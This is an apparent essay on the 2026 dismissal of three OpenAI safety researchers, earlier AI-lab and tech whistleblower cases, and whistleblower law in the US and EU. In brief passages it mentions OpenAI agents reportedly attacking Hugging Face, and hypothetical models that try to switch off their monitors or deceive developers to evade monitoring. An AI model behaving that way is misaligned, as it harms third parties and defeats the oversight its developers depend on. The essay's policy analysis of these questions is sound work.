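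In a 9 October reply reproduced by Financial Express, OpenAI said it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" and had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It gave no details of the breach because it generally keeps employment matters private. It agreed that companies should preserve monitorability and said it was finalizing contracts with outside assessors. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said all three fired employees had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

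These statements are not very informative. As Understanding AI pointed out, a company that had retaliated would have strong reasons to deny it, and an employee who had leaked would probably deny leaking. thezvi similarly argued that OpenAI would have expressed support for the letter's requests whether or not it meant to fulfil them.

A company can have good legal and practical reasons not to publish the details. For example, describing a leaked secret could repeat the leak. But OpenAI could still tell the researchers privately what they had done, and Balesni has invited it to write to them. The three say they never received a written explanation. OpenAI's lawyers may have advised against one in case of a lawsuit, which would be prudent but would also leave the researchers unable to defend themselves.

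### What is agreed, disputed and unknown

| Status | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Agreed | OpenAI dismissed the three after an investigation. Korbak and Balesni dealt with outside safety researchers as part of their work. Korbak used Signal for some of this. Wang opened an e-mail meant for an executive. |
| Disputed | Whether the three broke clear rules or mishandled sensitive information. Whether their safety work or their criticism contributed to the decision. |
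| Unknown | What information OpenAI thinks they mishandled. Who leaked to The Information. Whether other staff did the same things and kept their jobs. |

Both sides' main statements could be literally true. The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company, and OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. Someone who discussed permitted material on an unapproved app, or opened a message not meant for them, might fit both descriptions. The dispute would then mainly be about whether such conduct deserved dismissal.

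*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes Balesni's belief that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests. All three were outspoken, but this is only weak evidence for that belief, because an investigation into contacts with a well-known safety researcher would mostly turn up people who care about safety, whatever the investigators wanted to find.

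Some evidence favours OpenAI. In September Balesni wrote publicly that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing all humans, and Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. A petition for slower AI development was signed by 394 OpenAI employees. If OpenAI dismissed people simply for expressing such views, it would have had many more to dismiss. It may still have tolerated criticism in general but enforced its rules more strictly against three people whose work with outsiders had become inconvenient.

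The most useful missing fact is how OpenAI treated other employees who used Signal with outside researchers or opened a message by mistake. The dismissed researchers' account would become much more plausible if those employees kept their jobs, while OpenAI's account would become much more plausible if it had dismissed people with no record of safety advocacy for the same conduct.

### Congress and the promised assessors

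On 1 October, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, responded to the first reports by saying, "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers" (Common Dreams, *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*). Neither side had published any details yet.

Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and wanted it to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information.

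The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the report, executives replied that testing had to be quick to keep the releases on schedule. OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar in August. If the report is accurate, it is better evidence that OpenAI neglected a safety concern than anything yet public about the dismissals.

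The lawmakers asked for answers by 13 November. Unlike a subpoena, a letter can't compel a reply, and OpenAI does not appear to have published one. None of the three researchers appears to have announced a lawsuit by early December. A bill to protect AI whistleblowers was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

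OpenAI partly met the letter's first request on 16 November, when it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but said their access was nothing like an employee's, because they would stay only for short pilots, could not use OpenAI's Slack and could talk to only some of its staff. All three dismissed researchers said OpenAI was retreating from Altman's promise.

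In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI was not giving its assessors the access it had promised. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented an initial offer while talks were still going on. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) notes that neither side publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused.

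In their letter, the researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to limit outside access. Access did turn out narrower than Altman had promised, but the dismissals may not be the reason. Balesni recalls that outside auditors were already negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access the week he left.

### Timnit Gebru and Google

Timnit Gebru and Google disagree about whether she resigned. In 2020 Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, wrote a paper with colleagues inside and outside the company about the risks of large language models, including their energy use, the biases in their training data and the danger that readers would mistake fluent text for understanding. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees.

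Gebru replied with conditions, asking who had objected to the paper and how they had reached their decision. She said that if Google would not meet the conditions, she would discuss a date for leaving. She also wrote to an internal group for women and their allies, criticizing how Google had treated her and telling colleagues that their work on diversity was achieving nothing.

On 2 December Google rejected Gebru's conditions and said it accepted her resignation. It made her departure immediate because it considered her e-mail to the group inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said she had chosen to leave. He also said that the paper overlooked relevant research and that she had submitted it for internal review a day before the deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks.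 Members of her team replied that Google had often approved papers with less than two weeks' notice.

Gebru's departure looks more like a dismissal than an ordinary resignation, although her conditions made it easier for Google to call it a resignation. Google can fairly point out that she had raised the possibility of leaving, but she had offered to discuss a date. Google chose the date without her and cited her e-mail to colleagues as the reason for the hurry. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, later apologized that the episode had led some employees to question their place at the company, but did not say that the decision was wrong.

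The paper dealt mainly with published research, so secrecy played little part in this dispute. It mattered more two months later, when Google dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell. She had used a program to search her own work e-mail for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google said she had moved confidential business documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. An employee who collects evidence that her employer has behaved badly may easily break its data rules, which gives the employer a reason to dismiss her.

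### Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ryan Beiermeister

Leopold Aschenbrenner complained that OpenAI protected its secrets poorly. In 2023, as a researcher there, he wrote a memo warning that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. The Indian Express reports that he shared it with some board members later that year, after an outsider had hacked OpenAI and taken details about GPT-4. OpenAI said the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company.

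OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024, reportedly for leaking information. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, he said he had sent three outside researchers a document of ideas about safety and security for comment, after checking it for sensitive material. He called this normal practice at the time. When he asked what had been confidential, he said, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. He also said OpenAI had formally warned him for taking his memo to the board, and had told him the memo was the reason it was dismissing him rather than warning him again.

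OpenAI said that the concerns he raised, including to the board, did not lead to his departure, and that it disagreed with many of his claims about its work. If his account is right, OpenAI punished him for taking concerns to the board, whose job includes overseeing the company's managers. But most of the details come from him, and OpenAI has not published its records.

Ryan Beiermeister, the OpenAI executive in charge of product policy, opposed a planned "adult mode" that would allow sexual content in ChatGPT. OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026. CNN reports that the company accused her of discriminating against a male employee, an accusation she called "absolutely false". OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised.

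Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, note that she had objected to the launch and raised concerns about children's safety only weeks before. They argue that almost nobody could prove that OpenAI had retaliated. That is right, but OpenAI would find it just as hard to prove publicly that it hadn't, because it would have to disclose details of another employee's complaint, and that employee also has a claim to privacy.

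Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports Wang's claim that she and her colleagues were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out in suspicious circumstances. Several such disputes at one company are more worrying than one, but, as with resignations, the number means little without knowing how often OpenAI dismisses employees who have not criticized it.

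### OpenAI's exit agreements until 2024

Until May 2024, OpenAI could also put pressure on people who had left by choice. It paid staff partly in units that entitled them to a share of its future profits. Employees earned these units gradually and were supposed to own them once they vested. But the governing documents allowed OpenAI to cancel even vested units if a departing employee did not sign a general release within 60 days of leaving. The release included a non-disparagement clause that barred the employee from criticizing the company for life, and another clause barred them from revealing that the agreement existed.

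OpenAI was a private company, so employees could usually sell their units only when it organized a sale. It could exclude former employees from these sales, so someone who kept her units after leaving might still be unable to sell them.

Many companies offer departing staff extra money in exchange for silence, and an employee who refuses is no worse off than before. At OpenAI, a departing employee who refused risked losing pay she had already earned. If she had $2 million in vested units and there was a 10% chance that OpenAI would cancel them, refusing would cost her $200,000 on average. OpenAI later said it had never cancelled anyone's vested units, but the threat could still keep people quiet.

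Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign the agreement when he left in April 2024. Sayidali and colleagues put his vested equity at nearly $2 million. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the agreements in Vox on 17 May, days after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike had resigned. Altman said the next day that he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents from April 2023 that contained the clause and had Altman's signature.

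The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* reports that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later cited this in an affidavit supporting Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Markov concluded that Altman had lied to employees about what he knew. The signature shows that Altman approved the documents, but chief executives sign many long documents without reading every clause. At best, he was careless about a provision that could cost his employees a lot of money.

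Within about a week of the first article, OpenAI dropped the clause from its exit papers and promised not to cancel vested units. It also released former employees from their non-disparagement terms, except where the company had made the same promise in return. Kokotajlo kept his equity. Former staff still had to keep OpenAI's secrets, but they could now criticize it using public information.

### How colleagues respond to a visible punishment

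Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders. His account is second-hand, and he is in dispute with the company. thezvi noted that people at OpenAI had not commented publicly on the dismissals. They may have been afraid or may not have known what had happened.

Research in other workplaces makes it plausible that dismissing one employee affects whether others object. In a 1986 experiment, the management researcher Mel Schnake hired people for temporary clerical work and let some of them see a co-worker lose pay for poor performance. Those who saw this then produced more than those who had seen no punishment. Schnake measured effort, not willingness to object, but the result suggests that people change their behaviour after seeing a co-worker punished.

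*Why Employees Are Afraid to Speak* (2007), by James Detert and Amy Edmondson, drew on interviews at a large technology company. About half of the employees felt it was unsafe to speak up. Some repeated stories about colleagues who had said something publicly and were suddenly gone. The researchers treated these stories partly as myths, though even untrue stories can frighten people.

Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos found in *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021) that workers filed more complaints with the federal workplace safety regulator when their American state raised unemployment benefits, presumably because they would lose less income if their employer retaliated by firing them. The comparison is useful because individual workers do not choose when their state raises benefits. But a well-paid AI researcher, who may lose shares worth far more than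 any unemployment benefit, could react differently.

In 2010, the United States Merit Systems Protection Board, which protects federal employees from improper treatment, surveyed government staff. They said that saving lives, and whether their agency would act on a report, mattered more to them than the risk of reprisal when deciding whether to report wrongdoing. People may give answers that make them look good. In a 2005 review of earlier studies covering 18,781 people, Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran found that personal and workplace factors were more closely related to whether people said they would report wrongdoing than to whether they did.

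Linda Treviño argued in *The Social Effects of Punishment in Organizations* (1992) that employees judge whether a colleague's punishment is fair by whether the person deserved it and whether the employer followed a proper procedure. On this view, dismissing a proven leaker might reassure colleagues who want the company to protect its secrets, but it is more likely to frighten them if they can't find out what the person did.

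A safety researcher at OpenAI might talk to METR, use Signal, share drafts with outside experts and criticize the company on X. If OpenAI told her that only Signal was forbidden, she could stop using it and continue the other three. If she does not know which of the four led to her colleagues' dismissal, she may give them all up, including work that OpenAI says it wants her to do.

OpenAI may have learned from Aschenbrenner's case that giving specific reasons has disadvantages too. He says the company told him exactly what he had done wrong, and thezvi thinks the explanation made OpenAI look worse because critics could then argue about whether his offence was serious.

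## Whistleblowing and the laws that protect it

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. How well the law would protect a colleague of theirs who spoke to an outsider depends on what she reported, whom she told and where she worked. American law protects her fairly well if she tells a regulator that her company has broken a law, but much less if she tells an independent expert that nobody understands the company's newest model.

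### What counts as whistleblowing

*Organizational Dissidence* (1985), by Janet Near and Marcia Miceli, defines whistleblowing as current or former members of an organization disclosing "illegal, immoral, or illegitimate practices" under their employer's control, to people or organizations that may be able to act. Most researchers use this definition.

An internal report can meet this definition. The two OpenAI employees who reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring during tests, for example, told people who could have fixed it. Some scholars reserve the word "whistleblowing" for reports to outsiders, since telling a manager about a problem is often part of the job. The Supreme Court also took a narrow view in 2018, when it ruled that an employee who had complained only to his managers was not a whistleblower under the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial law.

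A leak to the press also counts as whistleblowing if it is about wrongdoing and publicity could lead someone to act. Whoever gave Facebook's privacy document to Motherboard probably qualifies, even if the motive was revenge, because the definition does not depend on motive. An employee who leaks the release date of a new model does not qualify, because the leak is not about wrongdoing.

Conversations with an outside evaluator such as METR are harder to classify. A researcher who answers METR's technical questions is usually just helping with an evaluation. If she tells METR that her company hid a bad test result, she is disclosing wrongdoing. METR can't order the company to act, but it can publish a report or complain to the company's directors, so her disclosure probably meets the definition of whistleblowing.

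Jacob Coxon's public resignation from Anthropic is a borderline case of whistleblowing. He was a former employee addressing a public that could pressure governments. But he disclosed little, because he mostly criticized plans that the companies had announced themselves, and people disagree about whether those plans are wrong.

### Dangers that break no law

Near and Miceli's definition includes immoral and illegitimate practices, but most American whistleblower law covers only illegal ones. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the United States has no single federal whistleblower law, and that protections for private-sector workers generally apply to specific kinds of wrongdoing. For example, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects people at public companies who report fraud against shareholders. California's general labour law protects an employee who reasonably believes she is reporting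 a violation of the law.

An engineer whose company cannot explain its model may have no violation to report, even if she thinks the model could cause a disaster, because no general law requires a company to understand what it builds. Two well-known technology whistleblowers got around this by arguing that their companies had misled investors.

### Frances Haugen and Facebook

Frances Haugen, a product manager who had worked on misinformation, left Facebook in May 2021 after copying tens of thousands of pages of internal documents. She gave the copies to the Wall Street Journal, and her lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the SEC, the American markets regulator. She alleged that Facebook's own research contradicted what it had told investors and the public.

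One document estimated that Facebook acted on as little as 3 to 5% of the hate speech on its site. In another, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse.

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said her claims gave a false picture of the company. He called it illogical to think that Facebook promoted content that made people angry, since advertisers do not want their ads next to it. The company also said that hate speech made up only about 0.05% of what users saw. It said that for eleven of the twelve problems in the Instagram research, all except body image, girls who had the problem more often reported that Instagram helped than that it made things worse.

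These replies are somewhat persuasive, because the share of hate speech that Facebook removes is a different measure from the share of views that contain hate speech. But the replies also show how useful the documents were, since both sides could argue about actual figures.

Facebook paused its plans for a children's version of Instagram after the first articles. Haugen testified to the Senate in October 2021, and two years later dozens of American states sued the company over harm to young users. The SEC does not appear to have announced any penalty based on her complaints, so most of the visible effects came through the press and politicians.

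Haugen's evidence was strong because Facebook's researchers had already measured the problems. If a company has never found out how its model behaves, a whistleblower has no such findings to disclose.

### Peiter Zatko and Twitter

Peiter Zatko's complaints were more directly about opacity. Twitter hired him as head of security in late 2020 and dismissed him in January 2022. That July he sent complaints to the SEC, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers.

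He alleged that about half of Twitter's staff had access to sensitive live systems, that about half of its 500,000 servers ran outdated software, and that the company had misled its regulators and directors about security. He also said Twitter did not reliably delete the data of people who closed their accounts, in some cases because it had lost track of the data. In September he told the Senate that the company did not know what data it had or where the data was.

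Facebook's engineers had written much the same about their own systems, but Zatko could also claim that Twitter was breaking a legal commitment. Twitter had settled a case in 2011 by promising the FTC that it would maintain a proper security programme. If a company has a legal duty to know where its data is, an employee who says it doesn't know is reporting a violation.

Twitter said it had fired Zatko for poor performance and ineffective leadership, and that his account was inaccurate and lacked context. Elon Musk cited the allegations when he tried to back out of buying the company, but he completed the purchase in October 2022. Neither the SEC nor the FTC appears to have ruled publicly on Zatko's main claims.

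According to the Wall Street Journal, Twitter had agreed in June to pay him about $7 million to settle a dispute over lost pay. The settlement barred him from speaking publicly about his time there but allowed him to speak to Congress and regulators. An AI researcher with a similar agreement could not have published a letter like Coxon's.

### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them were anonymous. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

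1. Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
2. To provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organization with relevant expertise.
3. To support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the public as well, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

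The last principle is the most controversial because it would sometimes let an employee publish confidential information. A company could reasonably fear that an employee who lost an argument would say that the channels had failed and then publish details useful to rivals or attackers. To limit this risk, the signatories accepted that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and, once an adequate anonymous process exists, should use it first. But they did not explain who would decide whether a process was adequate.

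OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and already had an anonymous hotline. By then it had dropped the threat to cancel vested equity from its exit agreements. But the letter asked companies for voluntary promises, and an employee usually can't sue over a broken promise unless it is part of a contract.

### The main laws compared

Since then, lawmakers have passed or proposed several laws that apply to AI companies. In the table, only the federal bill is not yet law.

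| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | To whom | Main remedies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or violations of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, certain managers and colleagues | Court orders, legal fees and other remedies under state law |
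| New York's general labour law | Employees, former employees and some contractors | Violations of law, or substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies | Reinstatement, back pay and sometimes punitive damages |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees | Violations of law, or substantial and specific danger to employees or to public health or safety | Managers and government agencies | Reinstatement, back pay, legal fees and up to $10,000 in extra damages |
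| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Employees, former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law, security weaknesses, or failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger | Managers, federal agencies and Congress | Reinstatement and double back pay |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, job applicants and others | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | The employer, public authorities and sometimes the public | Set by each country, including compensation |

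### What California's law protects

SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and matters most in practice, because OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco. It is also quite narrow. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as one where a model gives expert help with a biological weapon or carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

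The definition also covers damage that hasn't happened yet. The attack on Hugging Face caused far less than $1 billion in damage, but an employee could cite it as evidence that a later model might do more damage. The definition sets a minimum size for the harm but not a minimum probability, so it is unclear how likely the harm has to be. One lawyer could argue that a 0.1% chance of a million deaths is clearly material, and another that it is too speculative.

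The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law protects all employees who report violations of it, but only "covered employees" are protected when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. These are people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, a category the institute considers ambiguous. It probably includes someone who tests models for dangerous abilities, but perhaps not a pretraining researcher like Coxon. Lawmakers also removed contractors from the protections, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill.

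The section on retaliation is more favorable to employees. Under *California § 1107.1* (Counsel Stack, 2025), an employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that her information shows a danger or violation. If she sues, she must first show that her report probably contributed to her punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. A judge deciding whether to halt the retaliation temporarily must also consider the chilling effect on other covered employees.

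If this test applied to a dismissal like those at OpenAI, the employee would first have to show that she had made a protected report. A general reputation for caring about safety would not be enough. The company would then have to give the court evidence of the serious breach of trust it alleged, perhaps under seal.

The law also requires large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must tell the employee each month what it has done about her report and share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. Officers and directors do not receive reports that accuse them of wrongdoing.

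### New York and Illinois

Sayidali and colleagues write that most state laws protect only reports of legal violations, with New York as the exception. Illinois is another exception because its law has also covered reports of substantial and specific dangers since January 2025. Neither state requires a danger to meet California's threshold of 50 victims or $1 billion in damage.

Both states have also passed laws on frontier AI. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and does not appear to add whistleblower protections of its own, but New York employees will be able to report violations of it under the state's general whistleblower statute.

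These laws usually protect only people who work in the state, so they offer little to a researcher in San Francisco. Staff at Google DeepMind's London headquarters are better protected than most Californians in one respect, because British law has protected some reports of danger to health or safety since 1999, whether or not anyone broke a law.

### The proposed federal law

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with senators from both parties. It would protect people who report that a company failed to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2025), they could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their boss, and could win reinstatement and double back pay if the company retaliated.

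The phrase comes from the law that protects federal employees, so courts have already interpreted it. In 2003 Teresa Chambers, chief of the United States Park Police, told the Washington Post that staff shortages were making a busy parkway near Washington more dangerous. The government dismissed her. A federal court later said that whether the law protected her warning should depend on how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. Chambers won her job back in 2011. She did not need to prove that anyone had broken a law, but she could name a road, a number of patrol officers and an increase in accidents.

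The federal bill has considerable support but has not passed either chamber. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists endorsements from 22 groups. According to The Legal 500, Grassley tried and failed to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month.

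In June, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. But in July the Senate voted 50 to 46 to begin debating the bill, short of the 60 votes needed. Debate had still not begun by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

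A House proposal, the Great American AI Act, would also protect whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The proposal was later split into 11 bills, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Bills that have not passed expire when the new Congress begins in January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) describe Democrats as eager to investigate technology companies, but say it is not yet clear what the party will do about AI.

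### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and since 2 August 2026 it has applied to the AI Act. It protects someone who reasonably believes her information is true, even if she turns out to be wrong. If she shows that she reported a breach and then suffered harm at work, her employer has to prove that it acted for other, justified reasons.

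The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting channel in November 2025. People can send encrypted reports in any official EU language and receive replies without giving their names.

Unlike SB 53 and the American bill, the directive also protects some people who go public. An employee is protected if the authorities have failed to act in time, or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. This protection is close to the fourth principle of the Right to Warn letter.

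The directive does not cover dangers that break no EU law. A researcher in California could use the AI Office's channel, but European law may give her little protection if her American employer finds out and fires her.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal bill, which Politico obtained in October 2026. The bill would replace state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. It would also require AI developers to maintain whistleblower protections, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

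Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the company's draft bill would leave whistleblower laws to the states and that any override of state law should be narrow (thezvi, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). If the draft does what he says, SB 53's ban on retaliation would remain in force.

Among other things, SB 53 protects employees who report violations of SB 53 itself. If federal law removed the duty to publish a safety plan or report an incident, employees would no longer have violations of that duty to report. California's general labour law also protects employees who report violations of federal law, so it would cover reports about any federal duty that replaced the state one. How much protection employees lost would therefore depend on how strong the federal duties were.

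Critics thought those duties were too weak. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, who believed the bill would leave people less protected from catastrophic risks than existing law does. Encode had a stake because it had sponsored SB 53. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than a rival House bill.

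Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* notes that Anthropic said in June that states should keep full authority unless there was a strong federal law. Anthropic could reply that its draft was such a law, though Cimino conceded that parts of it could be improved. Anthropic has promised a rewrite to make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate whether a company can shut down a model.

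### An engineer who reports an uninterpretable model

Suppose an engineer tells her manager that the company cannot interpret a model it is about to use internally to write code, and the company dismisses her the next week.

An employee whose job is to build models may not be a covered employee under SB 53. Even if she is, "we don't understand this model" describes missing knowledge, not a specific danger. She would have a much better case if she could add that the model had tried to switch off its monitor in 3 of 100 tests and was about to get access to the company's servers.

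She could also check whether the company had broken a legal duty. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that addresses catastrophic risks from internal use. If the company had promised in its framework not to use a model internally until it could monitor the model's reasoning, using the model before then would break the law, and any employee could report it. Employees would have less to report if the framework promised very little.

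The company also has to report critical safety incidents to the state, and she could report one if the company didn't. FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* lists as one example a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The federal bill would help her more, because it has no threshold of 50 victims and does not depend on her job title. She would still need to point to a substantial and specific danger and argue that the company had not responded to it properly. New York and Illinois would apply a similar test to the danger. A judge who followed the reasoning in Chambers's case would consider how likely the harm was. She might be able to tell the judge only that the chance was between 0.01% and 5%, but she could argue that the harm would be so severe that even a small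 chance is substantial. No court seems to have decided such a case about an AI model.

In the EU, she would need to connect her report to the AI Act. The act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. However, it may not apply to a model that a company uses only internally and never puts on the market. Her case would be stronger if the company planned to sell the model in Europe later.

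### A researcher who tells an outside evaluator

Suppose a researcher thinks a new architecture makes a model's reasoning harder to read. He sends a description of the architecture, without permission, to an outside evaluator who assesses the company's models, and the company dismisses him.

SB 53 would probably not protect an employee who reported a concern to an evaluator, because evaluators are not on its list of recipients. The federal bill and New York's law don't include them either. Illinois protects some reports to a supervisor at an organization that has a contract with the employer, so the employee might have an argument if the evaluator had such a contract. He would still have to show a danger or a violation. The EU directive protects reports to the employer and the authorities, and an evaluator is usually neither.

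He could also face a claim for revealing a trade secret. A 2016 federal law gives people immunity if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It would not cover telling an evaluator about a lawful but worrying design.

He would have been safer sending the same description to California's attorney general, if he was a covered employee and reasonably believed that the design posed a catastrophic danger. The attorney general has legal powers that an evaluator lacks, but is less likely to understand the architecture. The law therefore encourages him to report a technical problem to an office that may need months to find experts to judge it.

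One remedy would be to add approved evaluators to the list of people who can receive protected reports. Lau and colleagues report that California passed a law in September 2026 for certifying independent AI evaluators. The resulting system could make this remedy practical. Companies could fairly object that every extra recipient makes leaks more likely, so a law expanding the list would need strict confidentiality rules for the evaluators.

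### How often employees expose wrongdoing

Employees expose a good deal of corporate wrongdoing. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17% of them, the media 13%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%.

Financial rewards seem to encourage whistleblowing. People who expose fraud against the government can sometimes receive a share of what it recovers. Such rewards are common in health care, where employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in industries where the rewards were less available, though health care may differ in other ways too. The federal AI bill offers no rewards, according to The Legal 500. Even if it did, an AI researcher with millions of dollars in shares would need a very large reward to make up for losing them.

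The study covers only detected frauds. In a later paper, the same researchers estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected, so employees probably expose much less than 17% of all frauds.

Fraud is also easier to expose than a hazard in an AI model, because someone inside the company usually knows about the fraud. Nobody at OpenAI could have reported its agents' attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, because the company did not find out until days later. But staff can report a missing safeguard before anything goes wrong, as the two who warned about test monitoring reportedly did.

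Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020) that American companies whose staff made more use of internal reporting systems tended to face fewer lawsuits and pay smaller settlements later. This does not prove that the reports prevented lawsuits, since well-run companies may both encourage more reporting and be sued less. But like Edmondson's finding about hospital units, it is a reason not to treat a large number of internal reports as a bad sign.

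### Retaliation in practice

Of the named employees who blew the whistle in the cases Dyck and colleagues studied, 82% said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. The cases were mostly serious public scandals, so the figure should not be applied to everyone who reports a problem.

Surveys of ordinary employees also find a lot of retaliation, but their figures vary too much to be very reliable. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American research group, found that in 2020, 79% of employees who reported misconduct said they had suffered retaliation, up from 44% in 2017. Employers probably did not become that much worse in three years. The surveys also count anything employees perceive as retaliation, from dismissal to being left out of meetings.

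Legal protection has often helped whistleblowers less than its supporters hoped. In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), the legal scholar Richard Moberly studied the first three years of cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Only 3.6% of whistleblowers won at the first stage, a Labor Department investigation, and 6.5% won on appeal. These whistleblowers faced a burden of proof much like the one in SB 53, so a retaliation test that favours employees evidently does not ensure that they win.

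Some of those complaints were probably weak, and Moberly's figures do not count private settlements. But he found that many people lost because the law did not cover their employer or the kind of wrongdoing they had reported, or because they missed the filing deadline, which was then 90 days. The federal AI bill would allow six years. Gaps in coverage could easily recur under SB 53, because the law is unclear about which employees it covers.

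There is much less evidence about frontier AI companies. None appears to publish a representative survey of whether staff know how to report a concern, believe the channel is anonymous or would use it. SB 53 does not require large developers to publish how many internal reports they receive.

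## Collective pressure from staff

American law gives an employee little protection for objecting to a practice that is dangerous but legal. Several hundred employees who object together may not need that protection, because dismissing them all would do the company too much harm. In 2018 such pressure led Google not to renew a military contract, and in 2023 it led OpenAI to reinstate the chief executive its board had dismissed.

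### Why numbers matter

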